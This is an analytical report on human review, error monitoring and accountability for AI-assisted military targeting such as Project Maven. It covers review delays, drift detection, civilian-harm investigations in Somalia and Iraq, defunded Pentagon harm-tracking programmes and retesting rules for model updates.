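The main objection to human review is that it takes time, during which targets can move and enemies can shoot. Hvylya reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill of Central Command said "shortening kill chains is universally good". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The idea, as Lyngaas explains it, is that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has the advantage. A slow review can also lead to deaths, because a launcher that escapes in the meantime may fire at a barracks or a city an hour later.

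The loss depends on how long targets stay in place. If they leave at random, then:

share lost = 1 − exp(−delay / average stay)

If launchers stay in place for 30 minutes on average, about 4% will leave during a 72-second review and about 15% during a five-minute review. Suppose a force has 100 candidates, of which 80 are launchers and 20 are civilian trucks that stay parked. If reviewers recognize half of the trucks as civilian in the short review, the force hits about 77 launchers and 10 civilian trucks. If they recognize 18 of the 20 in the longer review, it hits about 68 launchers and two civilian trucks. The longer review lets nine more launchers escape and spares eight more civilian trucks. A force can't compare the two options until it has measured how many errors its reviewers catch in each amount of time.

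The same formula gives a loss of almost zero for a building, because a building cannot move. The risk of losing a fleeting target was therefore no reason to hurry the review of the school in Minab. A commander may still want to hit many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can react, but that is a reason to start checking them earlier.

It also matters which step takes the time. According to Army Times, the 18th Airborne Corps took 743 minutes to pass a target digitally to the unit that would strike it in its first exercise with the system, in 2020, and Cogbill later said that this step took less than one minute. Most of that gain came before anyone shortened a human judgement. Adding a 30-minute review would still preserve 96% of the time saved.

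Speed also does not always protect a force's own troops. Horowitz and Kahn describe two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The missile's automatic tracking and its system for telling friend from foe failed, and established practice favoured the automatic settings.

Forces can answer most of the objection by matching the review to the risk:

| Situation | Usual time | How the gates apply |
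|---|---|---|
| Troops are under fire, or a launcher is about to fire | Seconds to minutes | The commander may override the record and source gates, and record her reasons by voice |
| A mobile target poses no immediate threat | Minutes | All gates apply, while a drone keeps the target in view |
| The target is a fixed site | Hours or days | All gates apply, and one analyst identifies the site without seeing its existing description |

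This fits the legal duty to do what is feasible, and it puts the longest reviews where delay does the least harm. No row allows anyone to override the lawfulness gate, though under fire the commander may have to make that judgement herself within seconds.

Busy people will call everything urgent, which weakens a system of tiers. A force can limit this by making urgency depend on facts that someone else can check. For example, a building would enter the first tier only if a named person reported fire coming from it, and a midnight deadline for the list would never qualify. Commanders should also expect more claims of urgency at the start of a campaign, when the lists are longest, so they need extra reviewers ready before the first day.

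## Finding errors after a system is in use

The gates in a review procedure depend on measured limits and error rates, which go out of date. Suppose a force fields its launcher classifier in spring, after desert tests that showed 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In June the contractor installs a retrained model. In July the enemy starts hiding launchers under awnings and setting out decoys, and in September the unit moves to the mountains. The spring figures were measured on a different model, against different enemy tactics and in different terrain.

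Maven has had similar trouble. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered it in Ukraine. According to Manson's book, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first generation of models had detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

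### Noticing a decline

A force can spot some signs of decline, or drift, without knowing what any vehicle really was, by tracking the share of vehicles the software flags, the average confidence score and the share of flags that reviewers reject. If the software flagged 6% of vehicles in spring and flags 3% in August, the force should find out why, because the enemy may have lost half its launchers or learned to hide them.

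A small weekly sample with ground truth is more informative. Suppose the test results imply that 80% of flags should be right. Each week, testers establish what 50 randomly chosen flagged vehicles were, and they raise an alarm if 33 or fewer were launchers:

| True share of flags that are right | Chance of an alarm in any one week |
|---|---|
| 80%, as expected | 1.4% |
| 70% | 32% |
| 60% | 84% |

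This rule would give a false alarm about once every 70 weeks. It would usually catch a fall to 60% in the first week, and a fall to 70% in about three weeks on average. It can't detect missed launchers, because it samples only flagged vehicles.

### From a log entry to a decision

To measure missed launchers as well, a force needs a full feedback loop. With invented figures for a month in which the software examined 10,000 vehicles and flagged 600, it would work like this:

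1. **Log every output and decision.** Each entry contains the image, the model version, the threshold, the score, any warnings, what the reviewer saw, her answer and the time. An identifier links the entry to any later strike and damage report.
2. **Establish what was there.** Testers randomly choose 150 of the 600 flagged vehicles and 940 of the 9,400 others. They use later images, a second drone or reports from the ground, without seeing the software's labels.
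3. **Estimate the error rates.** Of the 150 flagged vehicles, 90 were launchers, which suggests 360 among all 600. Of the 940 others, six were launchers. Each of those stands for ten vehicles, so the software missed about 60. Estimated recall is 360/420, or 86%, and the estimated false-positive rate is 240/9,580, or 2.5%.
4. **Compare them with the test results.** Allowing for chance, the false-positive rate is between about 2% and 3%, clearly above the 1% in the spring test. Recall could be anywhere from about 73% to 94%, so it may not have changed at all.
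5. **Retrain, restrict or withdraw.** The force stops using flags to nominate targets and uses them only to send drones for another look. Developers retrain the model on part of the new sample, and testers keep the rest to test the result. If the retrained model still misses the requirement, the force withdraws it from that theatre.

Checking 940 unflagged vehicles takes a lot of work, but testers can reduce it by checking a larger share of those that scored just below the threshold and a smaller share of the rest. They then count each launcher they find as 1 divided by its chance of being checked.

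The first step seems to have failed in the best-documented American case. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq.

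When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements could be true if the investigators had no record to consult, but in that case the lack of any indication isn't evidence that AI played no part. The exchange suggests that the people who investigate civilian deaths can't connect a strike to any logs Maven keeps, though it doesn't prove that Maven keeps none.

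Such a connection should be technically possible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products, according to its former director, Frank Whitworth. A strike record would need to include that disclosure and the model version.

### Which errors get investigated

Investigations usually take place after a strike, and often only when somebody reports civilian deaths. Airwars reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that their main purpose was to assess such reports. None examined the technology used to choose the target.

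This selection makes the software's error rate look lower than it is. Suppose the software flags 600 vehicles as launchers in a month, and 60% of those flags are right. Reviewers approve 200 of them, of which 184 are launchers. A study of struck vehicles would find that 92% were correct targets. That is a fair measure of the software and reviewers together, but if the software gets worse and the reviewers work harder to compensate, the figure may not change until they can't keep up.

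Damage assessments can also hide errors if the assessor assumes that the target was valid and checks only whether the weapon destroyed it. The assessor would then record a burnt-out baker's van as a destroyed military truck. If developers later use that record as a training label, they will be training the next model to classify similar vans as military trucks.

On 1 April 2018, an American strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, as The Intercept (2019) reported. A Pentagon inquiry, published by The Intercept and carried by the Pulitzer Center (2023), found that the strike had followed standard procedures. Nothing published connects this strike to Maven, but a monitoring system that relied on AFRICOM's first report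 would have counted five correct identifications.

Official counts of civilian harm also depend on how much effort goes into investigating. Airwars calculated that the United States had acknowledged 3% of even the lowest estimates of civilian harm in the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, compared with over a third of alleged casualties in the battle of Mosul in Iraq. Local sources alleged that one of the strikes in Syria killed at least 160 civilians. The US-led coalition twice rejected that report as not credible and reopened it only after wide press coverage. According to The Intercept (2020), AFRICOM's internal documents listed seven reports of harm to at least 18 civilians in Somalia in the first half of 2019, but the command acknowledged no casualties for that year.

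AFRICOM accepts responsibility for harm only when its strikes more likely than not caused it. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* describes a case from November 2025 in which reports of 10 to 12 deaths didn't meet that standard. The command didn't say whether it had interviewed witnesses. The standard may be reasonable for assigning responsibility, but failing to prove a report doesn't show that the target was correctly identified. If a force confirms 70 of 100 targets as valid and six as wrong, and can't resolve the other 24, its error rate is between 6% and 30%, and recording it as 6% would treat every unresolved case as a success.

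### Somalia before and after Maven

Outside monitors have tried to fill the gap. In November 2026, Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's models arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
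| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He also writes that other factors contributed to the increase, and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

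Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven may have contributed to the larger number of strikes by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes.

The rise in harm per strike is less certain. If 9 of the 64 earlier strikes (14%) and 31 of the 153 later ones (20%) harmed civilians, chance alone could easily explain the difference in groups this small.

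A before-and-after comparison also mixes Maven's effects with those of everything else that changed. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and relied more on private contractors. Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes between the designation and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. The surge therefore began months before Maven arrived, and only about a third of the "before" period fell under the looser rules.

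The method of counting changed as well. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. A change in who collects reports can change how many deaths the records include. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The table gives 104 for four years alone, probably because the new analysis includes strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility.

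Civilian deaths are an imperfect measure of identification errors, because a strike on a correctly identified target can also kill civilians. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations that linked civilian casualties to approval rules and to attacks at night. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, explained that a suspect may be easier to find at home at night, when his family is there too.

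To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need comparable strikes without it over the same period:

estimated effect = change in harm where Maven was introduced − change in harm where it was not

This calculation assumes that harm would otherwise have changed equally in both places. It also requires the list of strikes that used Maven, which Shabibi reports is classified. According to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported nearly all of some 13,500 American strikes in the Iran campaign, so there may be almost no strikes without Maven to compare them with. The Pentagon could create a comparison for future systems by giving them to similar units in random order.

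Palantir replied that Maven's technology is "critical to both deterrence, the avoidance of wars, and the protection of civilians". As Bot Mutiny summarises it, the reply contained no figures on harm or accuracy. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

### The case that AI makes targeting more precise

Supporters have offered more arguments and examples than measurements. The strongest public argument is probably Semafor's suggestion that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, because software can compare far more images and records than analysts can.

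This is a good argument for having software make such comparisons, but it doesn't show that software made them at Minab. Military experts told Semafor that reviewers who noticed anomalies would have asked for a computer-vision comparison of satellite images, and that it was unclear whether anyone had. Moore, who defended the use of algorithms in the 2024 strikes, said their benefit was speed. The Army's comparison of 20 people with a cell of 2,000 is also about output.

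Greater precision wouldn't necessarily mean fewer deaths. If software halved civilian deaths per strike but allowed three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Supporters' claims about precision and critics' claims about harm would both be correct. A useful evaluation therefore has to report wrong targets both per 100 strikes and in total.

The most convincing evidence would come from a test in which matched teams review the same historical target files, some with planted errors, and only half the teams use the software. If the teams with the software approved fewer wrong targets in the same time, the claim would have real support. No such result seems to be public.

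### Who would supply the data

The Pentagon had been building an organisation that could have supplied much of the ground truth. Its 2022 plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm had 11 objectives and 133 actions, including a shared data platform. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), reviewed the plan in May. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. The platform was due to open on 1 October 2025.

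In February 2025, however, officials proposed major changes to the programme. The defense secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department ended funding for the platform, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. They had not fully implemented any of the objectives by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. Some of the delay began before the proposal, because the steering committee did not assign lead offices until December 2024 and 15 parts of the department reported difficulty in hiring.

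The inspector general warned that the department might not comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. He recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one, so the recommendation remained unresolved. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that defunding the programme broke the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. A former chief of harm assessments called the review a "whitewash" that understated the damage, The Intercept (2026) reported. Just Security notes concerns about the new inspector general's independence. Both criticisms suggest the review is more likely to understate the losses than exaggerate them.

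According to the same Intercept report, the top American commander in the Iran war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The defunded database could have helped corroborate them. It could also have supplied outcomes for checking AI, if each strike record showed which software the planners had used.

Oversight of the AI itself is also short of staff. The Government Accountability Office found that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

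In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate reported AI failures. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes the two incidents in their letter, Minab and an aborted operation to intercept a vessel. In the second, intelligence distributed by Special Operations Command Pacific allegedly contained false AI-generated information. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing CNN, says the faulty document claimed a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The senators relied on press reports, and the material they released doesn't independently establish either failure.

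The aborted operation shows that investigations of civilian deaths miss AI errors that somebody catches in time. Nobody dies, so no harm assessment begins, even though the same error may recur the next day. Public registers don't fill this gap. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* records the 2019 strike on Barakat's vehicle, but the register added the entry seven years later and cites a single press article.

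The House defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, covering development, testing, procurement, deployment and operation. The House passed the bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, but a vote to begin debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* describes no such programme in the Senate bill, so the programme may not survive negotiations between the chambers. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's undated summary of the separate spending bill, cites the policy bill by its Senate number, which suggests that Congress had not enacted a final version when the committee wrote the summary.

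Even if it becomes law, incident reports alone won't give an error rate. Twelve reported errors in a month would be 12% of 100 outputs but 0.12% of 10,000. Reports may also rise because users have become more willing to make them. The programme would need the logs and random samples described above, and a rule for what to do when errors are found. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that no current rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

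### When an update should trigger retesting

Any change that can alter an output, or what a reviewer sees, should trigger at least a quick test before the force relies on it for targeting. How much testing it needs depends on the change:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced image model | Saved test images, new images, and conditions near the old limits |
| Different threshold | Recall and false positives at the new threshold, from stored scores |
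| New sensor, sensor software or compression | The same objects with the old and new equipment |
| New language model or instructions to it | Saved target files, including files with planted false statements |
| New database or link between databases | Planted outdated records, and whether warnings reach the final approver |
| New review screen | The share of planted wrong targets that reviewers reject |
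| New theatre, season or enemy tactic | A fresh sample with ground truth, even if the software is unchanged |

A higher overall score isn't enough reason to approve an update. Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 test vehicles and the new one on 920. The new model may have corrected 60 old errors and introduced 40 new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in about one test in 18. If 30 of the 40 new errors are civilian trucks labelled as launchers, while most of the corrected ones were missed launchers, the update has made civilians less safe.

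Testers should compare each version with both the original requirement and the previous version. If a rule allows each update to lose one percentage point of recall, ten updates can lower recall from 90% to 80% without breaking it.

Retesting can delay urgent repairs. If the enemy has found a paint pattern that hides its launchers, the weaker model stays in use until testing ends. To shorten the delay, the force can run the saved tests within hours, approve the new model only for the conditions in which it clearly does better, and keep the old version ready to restore. It can run field trials for the other conditions later.

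Pressure to update quickly will probably grow. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House bill includes a framework to speed up the security approval, deployment and governance of AI models on the Pentagon's platforms. No public rule seems to specify how large a change to a decision-support system must be to require a full retest. Without such a rule, the office that wants an update can avoid a full retest by calling the change minor.
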